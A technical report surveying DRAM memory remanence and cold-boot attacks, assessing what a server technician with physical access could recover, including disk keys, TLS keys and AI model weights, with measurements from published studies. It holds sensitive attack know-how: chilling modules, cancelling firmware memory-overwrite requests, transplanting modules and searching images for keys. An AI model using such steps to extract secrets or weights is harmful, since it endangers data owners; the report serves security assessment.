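# Memory remanence and cold-boot attacks on servers: what a technician with physical access could recover

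## What a running server holds in memory and what a technician can touch

Memory remanence is the survival of data in a computer's main memory after the power, or the constant refreshing the memory needs, has stopped. In a cold-boot attack, someone with physical access to a machine restarts it or cuts its power, then reads the remaining data before it fades. Specialists had known about remanence for decades, but it drew wide attention in 2008, when Halderman, Schoen and colleagues described in *Lest We Remember* how they had recovered the keys of several disk-encryption products from ordinary PCs.

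A server in a data centre faces different risks from a stolen laptop. It is hard to carry away, it runs day and night, and the people who open it to replace failed parts are often not authorised to see its data. Besides a disk key, its memory may hold the private keys of a large web service or the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture can run it.

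### How a memory cell keeps a bit and loses it

Nearly every computer uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as its main memory. Each DRAM cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor. One side of the capacitor is permanently connected to either the supply voltage or ground, depending on the block of cells, so a charged cell can mean 1 in one part of a chip and 0 in another.

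The capacitor in each DRAM cell leaks charge, so a cell that is not refreshed drifts to its ground state, which is either 0 or 1 depending on its wiring. A bit that already had that value almost never changes. The memory therefore decays towards a fixed pattern set by the chip's wiring, rather than towards random values. On random data, about half the bits of a completely decayed memory still match the original by chance, so an error rate of 50% means that no information about the original is left.

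To preserve data, the machine has to rewrite every cell before the cell loses too much charge. Hassan's 2023 doctoral thesis at ETH Zürich, *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, describes this refresh process. The memory controller, a circuit inside the processor, sends DDR4 memory a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds (or every 3.9). Typically 8,192 of these commands cover the whole chip, so each cell is refreshed every 64 milliseconds (or 32). The newer DDR5 standard shortens this interval to 32 milliseconds, and to 16 when the chip is hotter than 85 °C, because heat makes the charge leak faster.

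Refreshing a cell means reading it and writing it back. The chip connects a row of capacitors to a set of wires, and each capacitor slightly raises or lowers the voltage on its wire. An amplifier detects the direction of the change, reads it as 0 or 1, and drives the capacitor back to the full level for that value. This fully restores a cell that has lost part of its charge, provided the amplifier can still detect the direction of the change.

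Hassan defines a cell's retention time as how long after a write the chip can still read the data correctly. Retention times vary widely, but all cells share the same refresh interval, so it has to be short enough for the weakest of several billion. Most cells hold their data far longer than this interval of 32 or 64 milliseconds. Halderman and colleagues found that most of the modules they tried kept much of their contents for thousands of refresh intervals, and a thousand intervals of 64 milliseconds is about a minute.

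This is why calling DRAM "volatile" misleads people. The word means that DRAM isn't guaranteed to keep its contents without power, not that it is empty once power is lost. Losing power stops the refreshing but does not erase the cells. When power returns, the controller resumes refreshing, the amplifiers restore each cell's remaining charge to a full 0 or 1, and the decay stops, leaving any errors in place. As Halderman and colleagues point out, any program running on the machine can then read the remaining data with ordinary memory instructions.

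### The parts of an AI server

A server that trains or runs large AI models has two kinds of processor, each with its own DRAM. General-purpose processors (CPUs) run the operating system, handle the network and send data to the accelerators, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. The CPUs use memory modules (DIMMs), small circuit boards that plug into sockets on the motherboard and that a technician can remove by hand. The accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM sealed into the same package as the processor.

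The DGX B300 is a convenient example because its maker documents it publicly. It has two Intel processors and eight GPUs. NVIDIA (2025) lists its power draw as 14.5 kW and its weight as 168 kg in the version with its own power supplies.

| Part | Amount in a DGX B300 | Typical contents while the server runs | What a technician can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory modules | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB | Operating system, programs, keys, data on its way to or from the GPUs | Unplug them once the motherboard tray is out |
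| HBM on the GPUs | 8 × 288 GB, about 2.3 TB | Model weights and intermediate results | Nothing by hand: the memory has no socket |
| Cache drives | 8 × 3.84 TB | Working copies of data, on drives that can encrypt themselves | Replace them on site |
| Boot drives | 2 × 1.92 TB | Operating system, encrypted if the owner sets up software encryption | Replace them on site |

Eight fast network ports link the machine to others in its cluster, and further ports serve storage and management. One of these belongs to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the server and stays reachable when the main processors are off. The controller makes it difficult to cut the power unnoticed. NVIDIA describes what happens when someone unplugs the six power cables of the older DGX B200 one after another. Removing the first has no effect, removing the second and third triggers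 an alert from the management controller, and removing the fourth shuts the system down. During a scheduled repair, however, staff may expect such an alert.

Other manufacturers use similar designs. Supermicro's data sheet *GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NBRT* lists 32 memory module sockets and up to 8 TB of main memory for another eight-GPU machine. The DGX B200 also has 32 modules, totaling 2 TB, or 64 GB each.

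The largest systems differ. NVIDIA also sells whole racks wired to act as one computer. For its DGX GB200 rack system, it lists only the power supply modules, the module that manages them and the cache drives as customer-replaceable, so a customer's own technician has no routine reason to handle memory there. The next generation makes main memory removable again. Its Vera processor takes up to 1.5 TB on compact boards called SOCAMM modules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. On the early examples that ServeTheHome photographed in 2025, three screws held each module in place. NVIDIA had meant to introduce the modules sooner, but Klotz reported in Tom's Hardware that it had postponed them to the Rubin generation. TrendForce relayed a report that a Vera Rubin rack might ship with 28 TB of processor memory, instead of the roughly 55 TB NVIDIA had planned,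 alongside 20.7 TB of HBM.

### Secrets that have to be readable

Encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but to use the data, a program needs both its unencrypted form and the key. Halderman and colleagues explain that attacks on memory are so hard to prevent because a key in active use has to be stored somewhere, and most machines store it in DRAM. Some processors now encrypt everything they write to memory with a key that stays inside the processor, so what follows needs qualifying for those machines. Without that feature, a running server holds at least four kinds of secret in memory in readable form.

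Disk keys are the classic example. With software encryption, the operating system encrypts and decrypts blocks as it writes and reads them, so the key stays in main memory for as long as the disk is in use, even when the screen is locked. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard that releases a key only if the machine has started up in the expected way, cannot protect the key once it is in DRAM. It can even make the attack easier. In the default mode of BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, the TPM released the key at start-up without a password, so Halderman and colleagues could obtain it from a computer that had been off for a long time by switching it on first. Many servers must also restart unattended after a power failure, and where the local TPM alone releases the key, they probably share this weakness.

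Self-encrypting drives, like the cache drives in the DGX machines, partly avoid this problem. The drive's own controller encrypts the data and keeps the key, so main memory need not hold it. In the basic design that Halderman and colleagues discuss, though, software on the computer first writes the key into the controller, so the key passes through main memory at least briefly. They did not test any such drive, but they add that the controller must erase the key whenever a new operating system starts or somebody moves the drive to another computer.

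A server's memory can also hold the private key that proves its identity over TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. Anyone who copies that key can impersonate the server until its certificate expires or clients stop trusting it. Halderman and colleagues found several copies of the private key in the memory of a test machine running Apache, a common web server program. An operator can keep the key out of the server's memory by storing it in separate tamper-resistant hardware that performs the signing, at some cost.

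Memory can also contain login credentials. The same team found several copies of the user's password in the memory of Macs running the then-current Mac OS X. A server would probably hold fewer human passwords and more of the tokens that programs use to log in to storage, databases and other machines. Some of these tokens give wider access than the server itself does.

Model weights are the newest item and by far the largest. The accelerator multiplies its inputs by them continually, so they are best kept close by and in plain form. Hashrate Index, a company blog and so a weak authority, describes HBM as the memory that lets a chip keep a large model resident without constantly fetching it from somewhere slower, which matches the hardware's layout. The main working copy of the weights is therefore in the one kind of memory that nobody can unplug. The main memory modules may also hold a copy,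 left there when the software loaded the model or because part of the model runs from there, depending on the software and how the operator has set it up.

### The three forms of the cold-boot attack

Halderman and colleagues distinguish three ways to recover what remains in memory, of which the second and third each defeat a precaution that stops the one before. In a *restart*, the attacker reboots the machine into a small program that copies out the old contents of memory, but the operating system may be able to wipe its secrets as it shuts down. A *brief power cut* prevents that wipe because the machine loses power without warning, then starts again in the attacker's program. In a *module transplant*, the attacker cuts the power and reads the memory modules in another computer, so the original machine cannot clear its memory at start-up or refuse to run foreign software. The transplant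 depends most on remanence, since the data must last while the module is out of any socket. All three methods leave the HBM in place on the accelerators, although a restart or a power cut interrupts whatever was running there.

### The technician

This report considers a technician who is allowed to open the server and replace parts but has no password or account on it and no accomplice who has one. The technician has between a few minutes and an hour at the machine, sometimes alone and sometimes with an escort who may not understand the work.

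For work on a DGX B300, NVIDIA lists four screwdrivers, an antistatic strap, labels, a box cutter and a "crash cart", which is a trolley with a screen and keyboard for plugging into a server directly. Such ordinary tools don't rule out an attack, because Halderman and colleagues used no special devices or materials for theirs, and a laptop in a technician's bag draws no attention. An attack that uses a custom-made circuit between a memory module and its socket would take much more preparation.

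Technicians who are permitted to open a server can replace many of its parts. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* has chapters on replacing power supplies, fans, memory modules, data drives, boot drives and the module that contains the management controller, but none on replacing a GPU. Manufacturers do restrict who does the work. For example, Lenovo's *Replace components in the tray (Trained technician only)* limits it to trained technicians. Training helps prevent damage to the hardware but has little bearing on whether a technician is honest.

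The official procedure cuts power to the memory before a technician can reach it. NVIDIA's *Motherboard Tray* requires the system to be shut down, its cables unplugged and the tray completely removed before anyone adds or replaces a memory module or the TPM. Under NVIDIA's *DIMM Upgrade and Replacement*, a technician replacing a failed module shuts down the system, labels and unplugs the cables, pulls out the tray, takes off its lid, finds the module, removes the plastic air baffle, and then swaps the module. By then the memory has probably been without power for several minutes, so its data has had time to fade. A dishonest technician might skip some steps, but would still have to pull out the tray after unplugging the system to reach the module.

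Whether those minutes are enough for a technician to recover the keys or the weights has to be measured, and the answer may differ between the two. A 256-bit disk key is 32 bytes long, so very little has to survive for the key to be recoverable, though the attacker must find it among terabytes of data and end up with every bit correct. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. It is unclear whether the removable modules contain a usable copy of the weights at all, and whether anyone could read out or carry away that much data in the time.

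The two questions are linked. If the weights are also stored on a drive with software encryption, a technician who has the disk key and can copy or remove the drive can get the weights without touching the HBM.

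## How long DRAM keeps data without power

Under the official procedure, a technician reaches a memory module several minutes after it loses power. The amount of data it still holds depends on how fast its cells leak charge, which varies between chips, between cells and, most of all, with temperature. Published measurements range from total loss in under a second at room temperature to no loss after a week in liquid nitrogen.

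### Weak cells and typical cells

Charge leaks from a cell through its capacitor and through the transistor that connects the capacitor to its wire. Small manufacturing differences make some cells leak much faster than others. *On the retention time distribution of dynamic random access memory (DRAM)* (Hamamoto, Sugiura and Sawada, 1998) reports that the retention times in a chip fall into a main distribution and a separate tail of weak cells. The weak cells determine how often the chip must be refreshed, but the main distribution matters more for an attack because an attacker can tolerate some errors.

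In *An Experimental Study of Data Retention Behavior in Modern DRAM Devices*, Liu, Jaiyen and colleagues measured how much longer than the refresh interval DRAM cells keep their data. They tested 248 DDR3 chips from five manufacturers in a temperature-controlled box. In each test they filled the memory, stopped the refresh for a timed interval with the power still on, restarted it and looked for changed bits. At 45 °C no cell lost its bit in less than 1.5 seconds, more than twenty times the refresh interval of 64 milliseconds. After 6.1 seconds, fewer than one cell in ten thousand had failed in every chip family.

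Part of this margin exists because the chips also have to work when hot. Liu and colleagues calculate that a retention time of 1.5 seconds at 45 °C corresponds to about 126 milliseconds at 85 °C, only twice what the standard requires.

When memory holds random data, half the cells start out charged, and only a charged cell can lose its bit. The error rate after *t* seconds is therefore half the share of charged cells whose retention time is shorter than *t*. An error rate of 10%, for example, means that one charged cell in five has lost its charge. The error rate follows an S-shaped curve over time because a few weak cells fail early, most of the others fail within a fairly short span, and the last ones take a long time. Halderman and colleagues saw this shape on every machine they measured.

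### Why cold memory lasts longer

As a rule of thumb, the leakage rate doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so the retention time halves. *Reducing DRAM Access Latency by Exploiting DRAM Leakage Characteristics and Common Access* (2016) gives this rule, and *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* (2016) describes the increase as "almost double".

If a module keeps its data for 3 seconds at 20 °C, and that time doubles with every 10 °C of cooling, then cooling it to −50 °C would double the time seven times, to 384 seconds, or a little over 6 minutes. Warming it to 50 °C would halve the time three times, to less than half a second.

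Liu and colleagues measured a slightly weaker effect. They tracked weak cells at five temperatures between 50 and 70 °C, using four modules of the only type in their collection that had a temperature sensor. Retention time fell by 39.2% per 10 °C in the most common case and by 46.5% in the worst case. These small differences from 50% compound over 70 degrees. The table applies all three rates to the module that lasts 3 seconds at 20 °C.

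| Temperature | Retention falls 50% per 10 °C | Falls 46.5% | Falls 39.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 0.4 s | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 20 °C | 3 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| 0 °C | 12 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| −20 °C | 48 s | 37 s | 22 s |
| −50 °C | 6.4 min | 4.0 min | 1.6 min |

The cold rows are rough estimates, since −50 °C is a hundred degrees below the range in which Liu and colleagues worked. Heat-dependent leakage falls more steeply as the chip gets colder, which would make the actual retention times longer than estimated. In extreme cold, though, most of the remaining leakage comes from electrons tunnelling through barriers, which depends much less on temperature, so no single rate holds down to liquid-nitrogen temperatures.

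### The measurements of 2008

Researchers knew long before 2008 that cooling DRAM makes it keep data longer. Halderman and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment in which DRAM cooled with liquid nitrogen lost no data in a week without refresh. They also quote a 2001 book by Ross Anderson, who warned that some memory chips kept data for several seconds even at room temperature. Very little had been published by then about what this meant for security.

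"Lest We Remember: Cold Boot Attacks on Encryption Keys" reports tests on a desktop and five laptops dating from 1999 to 2007, which covered three generations of memory (SDRAM, DDR and DDR2). The researchers filled parts of the memory with a pseudorandom pattern, removed the power for a measured time and compared what remained with the original. At each machine's normal operating temperature, which ranged from 25.5 to 44.1 °C, the machine that lost data fastest had lost all of it in about 2.5 seconds. Newer machines generally lost data sooner than older ones, which the researchers attributed to denser chips.

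"Lest We Remember" reports that the slowest machine lost all its data after 35 seconds on average, but the paper's own table of errors shows that two machines still held some data, one after one minute and the other after six. The table is the better guide. Its right-hand column gives the results of a second series of tests, in which the team cooled the memory modules of four machines to about −50 °C with ordinary duster spray before cutting the power.

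| Machine | Memory | Time without power | Error at operating temperature | Error at about −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1999) | SDRAM | 60 s | 41% | none |
| | | 300 s | 50% | 0.000095% |
| B (2001) | DDR | 360 s | 50% | none |
| | | 600 s | 50% | 0.000036% |
| C (2003) | DDR | 120 s | 41% | 0.00105% |
| | | 360 s | 42% | 0.00144% |
| D (2006) | DDR2 | 40 s | 50% | 0.025% |
| | | 80 s | 50% | 0.18% |

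Machine D had the newest memory of the four and benefited least from cooling, but its error rate was still only 0.18%. At that rate, a 256-bit key would survive with no wrong bits about 63% of the time, if the errors are independent.

The result for machine D is also a rough check on the rule of thumb that retention time halves with every 10 °C rise. By that rule, 80 seconds at −50 °C correspond to 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at operating temperature. This machine's plotted decay at operating temperature was complete within about 2.5 seconds, so a very low error rate after a few tenths of a second fits the flat start of the S-shaped curve.

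In a last test, the team cooled machine A's module to −50 °C, cut the power, and moved the module into liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C for an hour. When they put it back in the machine, 14,000 bits (0.17%) in a one-megabyte test region were wrong. The same module had lost far less data in five minutes at −50 °C, so perhaps most of these errors occurred while the team was moving it into or out of the nitrogen.

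The decay was also predictable. Only about 0.05% of the cells regularly decayed away from the ground state of their block. Each cell decayed after a consistent length of time, and the cells decayed in largely the same order at different temperatures. Someone who has the module can therefore measure afterwards which bits were most likely to have changed.

Liu and colleagues found less regular behaviour among weak cells. Many of them switched at random between longer and shorter retention times, sometimes by more than a factor of four, and the data in neighbouring cells also affected when a cell failed. On average, 87% of the cells that failed in one round of tests passed at least one other round. Liu and colleagues looked only at the small minority of cells that fail within 6 seconds, so the order of failure can still be stable for the great majority.

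### Burn-in

A different effect is also called data remanence. In *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices*, Gutmann describes how long use can change a memory device's electrical characteristics. A cell that stores the same value for a long time may keep a lasting physical trace of it, called burn-in. Halderman and colleagues report that Gutmann therefore advised against keeping a key in one memory location for more than several minutes.

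A cold-boot attack relies on leftover charge rather than burn-in, so it works even if the data was in memory only for a moment. Leaving the power off for a few minutes removes that charge but would not reverse burn-in, which is a physical change in the cell. Burn-in would be a concern on a server because a disk key can stay at the same address for months, but mainly for modules that leave the building for repair or disposal.

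### DDR3 and a failed replication

In *On the Practicability of Cold Boot Attacks*, Gruhn and Muller (2013) tried to verify the original 2008 study on 17 systems and configurations. Their measurements for DDR1 and DDR2 memory largely agreed with the earlier results, but they could not reproduce the attack on any of the five DDR3 configurations.

Almost all the DDR3 cells measured by Liu and colleagues held their data for more than 6 seconds without refresh at 45 °C, although with the power on. This suggests that DDR3 does not lose data too quickly to be attacked. The data may instead appear lost because of memory scrambling, in which the processor mixes data with a pseudorandom pattern before writing it to memory. *Lest We Forget* (Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling, 2016) describes cold-boot attacks on scrambled DDR3 memory. If the machine chooses a new pattern when it restarts, even perfectly preserved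 data reads back as noise, with an error rate of 50%.

A 50% error rate after a restart can therefore mean either that the memory cells have lost their charge or that the machine is decoding intact data with the wrong pattern. Some of the evidence on newer memory is ambiguous for the same reason.

### Tests on DDR4 and DDR5

The best current evidence is *Research of RAM data remanence times* (2024), a series of tests by the firmware company 3mdeb with support from the privacy group Power Up Privacy. 3mdeb wrote a small program that runs before any operating system loads, fills nearly all memory with a pseudorandom pattern and, after a power cut, counts the bits that have changed. The program is public, so operators can run it on their own hardware.

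The company began with one DDR5 laptop and one DDR4 desktop. It recovered no usable data from the laptop in its office, at up to 24 °C, so it moved the tests to an air-conditioned room at 19 to 20 °C. Even there, the laptop's memory lost its data in less than a second. In the three best attempts, with the power cord unplugged and reconnected by hand as fast as possible, 36% to 41% of the bits had changed.

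The desktop's 4 GB Kingston module behaved quite differently, with only 0.08% of its bits wrong after an immediate restart. The error rate was 6% after 10 seconds, 23% after 30 seconds and 46% after a minute, and it reached 49.5% only after two minutes. Half the charged cells had therefore lost their charge after just over 30 seconds. The chips on the module decayed at different speeds, and one lost more data than the rest throughout the first 50 seconds. Since each chip supplies a fixed group of bits in every 64-bit word, one leaky chip damages part of every word.

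3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* extended the tests to twelve modules in four machines, at about 18 to 19 °C. 3mdeb turned each machine off both by cutting the power and by a normal shutdown, and treated an error rate of 49.5% as total loss. The table combines the results of both rounds.

| Machine | Module | Error on immediate restart after a power cut | Error on immediate restart after a shutdown | Longest time to reach total loss |
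|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, DDR4 | Apacer, 4 GB | 8% | 19% | 5 s |
| | Apacer, larger | 48% | 24% | 7 s |
| | Tigo | 50% | 50% | immediate |
| Laptop, DDR5 | W-NM56S508G | 36–50% | 15% | 1 s |
| | W-NM56S516G, larger | 43% | 31% | 4 s |
| | Samsung | 50% | 38% | 1 s |
| Desktop, DDR4 | Kingston, 4 GB | 0.08% | 0.13% | 120 s |
| | Kingston, 8 GB | 50% | 49% | 1 s |
| | G.Skill | 50% | 50% | immediate |
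| Desktop, DDR5 | Three modules | 50% | 50% | immediate |

Eleven of the twelve modules lost all their data within 7 seconds, most of them much sooner. 3mdeb concludes that on most modules too little useful data remains after about 3 seconds. The exception, a 4 GB Kingston module, kept data far longer. An owner could not predict this from the label, since the 8 GB version from the same product family lost its contents almost at once.

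Some kinds of data stay recognizable at higher error rates than others. In 3mdeb's simulations, a sentence of plain text was already close to unreadable at a 10% error rate, while some outlines in a picture were still visible at 40%.

3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* advises people to stay with a machine for two minutes after turning it off, unless they have tested their own modules. That wait allows for a module like the 4 GB Kingston. The advice covers DDR4 and DDR5 memory without error correction, indoors and at room temperature.

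#### Was the charge really gone?

3mdeb does not state whether it had switched scrambling off, but its program would detect some forms of it. After writing the pattern, the program restarts the machine without cutting the power and excludes any part of memory that has changed. This would reveal a scrambling pattern that changes at every restart, but not one that changes only when the power comes back.

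On three of the four machines, at least one module had far fewer than 50% errors after the power had been off, which could not happen if the machine had switched to a new pattern. The losses on those machines are therefore probably real. This is clearest where the errors rose in steps. On the larger DDR5 laptop module, they rose from 31% immediately to 46% after 2 seconds and 50% after 4 seconds.

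The DDR5 desktop is the doubtful case, because none of its three modules ever returned data more accurately than chance. This 50% result does not establish that the cells lose their data immediately, since a new scrambling pattern at power-on could also have produced it. Memory encryption would have had the same effect, but 3mdeb had turned off Intel's memory encryption on that machine.

Even the losses that look real are faster than expected. By any of the three temperature rates, the DDR3 chips that Liu and colleagues tested should hold nearly all their data for more than 20 seconds at 18 °C. Newer and denser cells may leak faster. Cutting the power stops the refresh and also removes the voltages that keep the cells' transistors off, and the start-up that follows may disturb the remaining data. Neither team compared stopping the refresh with cutting the power on the same module, so how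 much each cause contributes is unknown.

#### Limits of these tests

3mdeb ran each series once, on a single unit of each module, and did not control the temperature. It switched the power by hand, which is too coarse to time effects that last less than a second. The measured error rates are therefore rough. One DDR5 laptop module, for example, had 36% errors after an immediate restart in one test and almost 50% in another, under nominally the same conditions.

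3mdeb also chilled none of its modules. Yitbarek and colleagues measured chilled DDR4 in their work on scrambling, but the cold behaviour of 3mdeb's DDR5 modules has to be extrapolated. At the rates above, a module that is empty after a second at 18 °C would keep data for at most between half a minute and two minutes at −50 °C. The DDR5 desktop has no starting value, so the same estimate cannot be made for it.

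None of the twelve was a server module. 3mdeb's method does not work on machines with ECC memory because their firmware overwrites all of the memory at start-up. Moving a module to another machine avoids this step.

### What changes in a server

When a server loses power, its memory is warmer than 3mdeb's test modules were. *Reducing DRAM Latency at Low Cost by Exploiting Heterogeneity* reports temperature measurements from a server cluster and a desktop, and concludes that most modules run well below the 85 °C for which manufacturers design them. In the desktop, the temperature around the memory never exceeded 50 °C with the processor fully loaded. A module that keeps its data for 3 seconds at 20 °C would keep it for about half a second at 50 °C. The module would cool after the shutdown, but too slowly to save much data.

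HBM probably keeps data for even less time. *Reducing DRAM Access Latency by Exploiting DRAM Leakage Characteristics and Common Access* notes that this kind of stacked memory may run significantly hotter than ordinary modules because its layers are so close together. If its cells leak like those of other DRAM, the copy of the model weights on the accelerators should fade sooner than the data in main memory.

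Server modules also tend to have high capacities. The modules in a DGX B200 hold 64 GB each, while those 3mdeb tested were laptop and desktop parts, some as small as 4 GB. Liu and colleagues found that among chips from the same manufacturer, newer, higher-capacity ones always had more retention failures than older, lower-capacity ones. In *An Analysis on Retention Error Behavior and Power Consumption of Recent DDR4*, Mathew, Schultheis and colleagues also associate the shrinking of DRAM with worse retention.

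This suggests that server modules hold their data no longer than most of those 3mdeb tested, but the pattern has exceptions. The larger of the two related DDR5 laptop modules kept its data slightly longer than the smaller one. Halderman and colleagues also point out that manufacturers have a reason to lengthen retention times, since memory that needs less refreshing uses less power. Operators who want to rely on fast decay would have to measure their own modules, and 3mdeb's program cannot do that on a machine with ECC memory.

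Cooling can greatly extend these times, but only if the module is cold when it loses power or is cooled almost immediately afterwards. Low temperature slows further leakage but does not restore cells that have already lost their charge. If the modules in a DGX machine behave like most of those in 3mdeb's tests, they have lost their data by the time the technician has pulled out the tray. A server that can be opened while it is running lacks this protection, because the technician can cool the modules before cutting the power.

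## Attacks carried out on whole machines

To use data that survives a power cut, an attacker must read it out and find the secret in it. Researchers have done both on laptops, desktops, phones and an industrial controller. Many of these machines were easier targets than a server because they did not clear their memory when they restarted.

### Disk encryption in 2008

Halderman and colleagues attacked five disk-encryption products while the encrypted disk was in use, and recovered keys from all five.

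| Product | System | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BitLocker | Windows Vista | Both AES keys, which opened the disk |
| FileVault | Mac OS X on an Intel Mac | 128-bit AES key, no wrong bits |
| TrueCrypt 4.3a and 5.0a | Linux | 256-bit AES key, no wrong bits |
| dm-crypt | Linux | 128-bit AES key, no wrong bits |
| Loop-AES | Linux | All 65 AES keys |

The BitLocker attack was almost fully automatic. The researchers cut the power to a running laptop and restarted it from an external disk. Their program then saved the contents of memory, searched them for possible keys, tried the candidates in combination and opened the encrypted disk, letting the researchers browse its files normally. On a laptop with 2 GB of memory, this took about 25 minutes. BitLocker used the same two keys for every sector, so one correct pair opened the whole disk.

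The FileVault key alone decrypts 4,080 of every 4,096 bytes on the disk. The other 16 bytes depend on a second key, which was also in memory.

Loop-AES's precaution against burn-in made this attack easier. The software kept two copies of each key schedule, the set of round keys that a cipher computes from its key. One copy had every bit inverted, and the software swapped the two periodically so that no memory cell stored the same value for long. An attacker can use the inverted copy to recognise the keys and correct errors in them.

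To find the private key on their Apache web server, the team searched memory for the byte sequences that mark the standard format for storing such keys. The search produced no false positives. The paper gives no error rate for this test.

The team cut the power only briefly in the tests where the paper describes how they did it, which helps explain why the keys were recovered without errors. *One key to rule them all* (2021), a paper on Android encryption, also notes that most bits are still correct after such a brief cut. None of the accounts mentions moving a memory module, so the evidence for the module transplant comes from the team's separate tests on cooled modules.

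Halderman and colleagues copied 1 GB of memory over a network cable in about 30 seconds, or to a USB flash drive in about 4 minutes. At the network rate, copying the 2 TB in a DGX B300 would take about 15 hours, but current ports and drives are much faster. The team also installed the copying program on an iPod that still worked as a music player, so a bag search might not reveal the tool.

### A forensic assessment

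Carbone, Bean and Salois examined whether investigators could use the technique to collect evidence, in work for Canada's defence research agency (*An in-depth analysis of the cold boot attack*, 2011). They tested six computers, mostly with the program the 2008 team had published. It worked in all but one experiment, in which it saved only part of the memory.

In the study's large-memory tests, the researchers saved 14 GB from a Dell Precision 690 workstation, and 24 GB with more memory installed. The larger image is about one eightieth the size of the main memory in a DGX B300. These sizes do not indicate how much of the original data was still correct, because a complete memory image can contain decayed or overwritten data.

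Carbone and colleagues recommend the cold-boot attack only as a last resort, because nobody can guarantee that the data will stay intact. They advise an investigator with an administrator account to copy the memory with ordinary software instead. If the investigator has no account, like the technician in this report, they would choose a cold-boot attack over the other hardware methods of the time, which used a FireWire port or a special plug-in card.

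They were cautious partly because they thought a court would probably reject data reconstructed from decayed memory. A thief doesn't need to satisfy a court and can test a recovered key on the encrypted disk, so an image full of errors is good enough if it contains one usable key.

Their experiments also suggested that charge left in a motherboard's components can affect how fast the memory decays. This might help an attacker who restarts the machine, but not one who has already taken the module out of its socket.

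### Phones with soldered memory

Phones posed a different problem because their memory chips are soldered in place and the phones cannot start from a USB drive. *FROST* (Müller and Spreitzenbarth, 2013) described a cold-boot attack on the Samsung Galaxy Nexus. The researchers chilled the phone, interrupted its battery power for less than half a second and restarted it with their own recovery software. They recovered emails, photos, contacts, calendar entries, Wi-Fi credentials and the disk-encryption key from its memory.

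At the phone's normal temperature, almost no bits had changed after the shortest power interruption, but about half had after one to two seconds. Müller and Spreitzenbarth had filled the test memory entirely with ones, and complete decay on this phone would have changed 87.5% of them, so a 50% change does not indicate total loss here, although it would for random data.

The main obstacle was the bootloader, the program that controls which software a phone may start. The researchers had to unlock it before they could run their own software, and unlocking it erased the user's encrypted data but left the memory intact. They could therefore recover the correct disk key, but the data it would have decrypted was gone. The attack could break the disk encryption only if the owner had already unlocked the bootloader, which the researchers thought few people did.

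A server's disk key is of little use to someone without access to the encrypted drive. Technicians who replace drives can often access both the key and the drive.

### Firmware that clears the memory

The simpler forms of the attack fail if the machine's firmware clears the memory before running any other program. Firmware is the built-in software that starts the machine and then loads the operating system.

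Olle Segerdahl and Pasi Saarinen, consultants at the security company F-Secure, encountered this safeguard when they tried the 2008 attack on newer laptops. In an interview, *Reinventing the Cold Boot Attack* (Michael, 2018), they recall that their first memory image from an 8 GB machine could be compressed to 20 MB because almost all of it was blank.

The cause was the memory-overwrite request, a safeguard that Pilkey (2018), in *The Chilling Reality of Cold Boot Attacks*, attributes to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. The operating system sets a marker when memory contains secrets. During a normal shutdown, it removes the secrets and cancels the marker. After a crash or power cut, the marker is still set, so the firmware clears the memory at the next start. Manufacturers could have made the firmware clear the memory at every start, but that might add a couple of seconds each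 time.

The laptops were vulnerable because they stored the marker on a flash chip on the motherboard, together with the firmware's other settings. Segerdahl and Saarinen used a small device to change the chip's contents directly, which cancelled the request. They could use the same method to change the settings that restrict starting from a USB drive. Opening a laptop and finding the chip took a couple of minutes, and the attack itself took seconds.

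The two consultants reported that the method worked on all the PCs they had tried, including Apple laptops other than the newest MacBook Pro, which handled disk encryption in a separate chip. The company's announcement gives neither the number of machines tested nor a success rate, so it is hard to check how broadly the claim holds. The announcement is also about laptops, and the interview hardly discusses desktops.

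F-Secure advised companies to configure laptops to shut down or hibernate when not in use and to require a PIN at start-up. Neither measure suits a server that runs continuously and must restart unattended.

#### Why ECC machines always overwrite

Servers have another reason to clear their memory. They normally use ECC memory, which stores check bits beside the data so that the memory controller can detect and correct errors. When the power comes on, the check bits may not match the data. As 3mdeb explains, reading the memory before writing to it would produce errors and stop the machine, so the firmware first overwrites all of it, usually with zeros.

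3mdeb saw the effect on a Supermicro X11SSH server board. About half the bits in its test pattern had changed, as they would in fully decayed memory. But every change was from 1 to 0, whereas decay normally changes bits in both directions. This suggests that the firmware overwrote the memory, so the test does not show how much data had survived until the firmware ran.

That result comes from one board, but Halderman and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in 2008, mainly on high-end desktops and servers, and found no option to turn it off. They believed that many machines designed for ECC memory clear their memory even when ordinary modules are installed.

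This clearing happens whether or not the operating system requests it, so cancelling the request would probably not prevent it. On such a server, the attacker's program would normally have nothing to read after a restart or a brief power cut.

An attacker can still avoid memory clearing by moving the modules to another machine. 3mdeb points out that clearing only helps if the machine used to read the modules performs it. Saarinen likewise warned that none of the laptop safeguards help when the memory is removable.

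### Taking the memory out

Some attacks don't run any program on the target. Red Balloon Security, a New York company, built a robot to remove memory chips from embedded devices, the small computers inside products such as phones and factory equipment. Recon's *Ice Ice Baby* (2023), the abstract of a conference talk about the robot, describes an apparatus that works with DDR1, DDR2 and DDR3 chips and costs less than a thousand dollars to build.

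The robot keeps the memory chips at −50 °C while the device is running, then pulls them off to be read in separate hardware. Some memory controllers spread the bits of each word over several chips, so the robot has to remove all the chips at the same moment. Otherwise, the pieces would come from different states of the running program.

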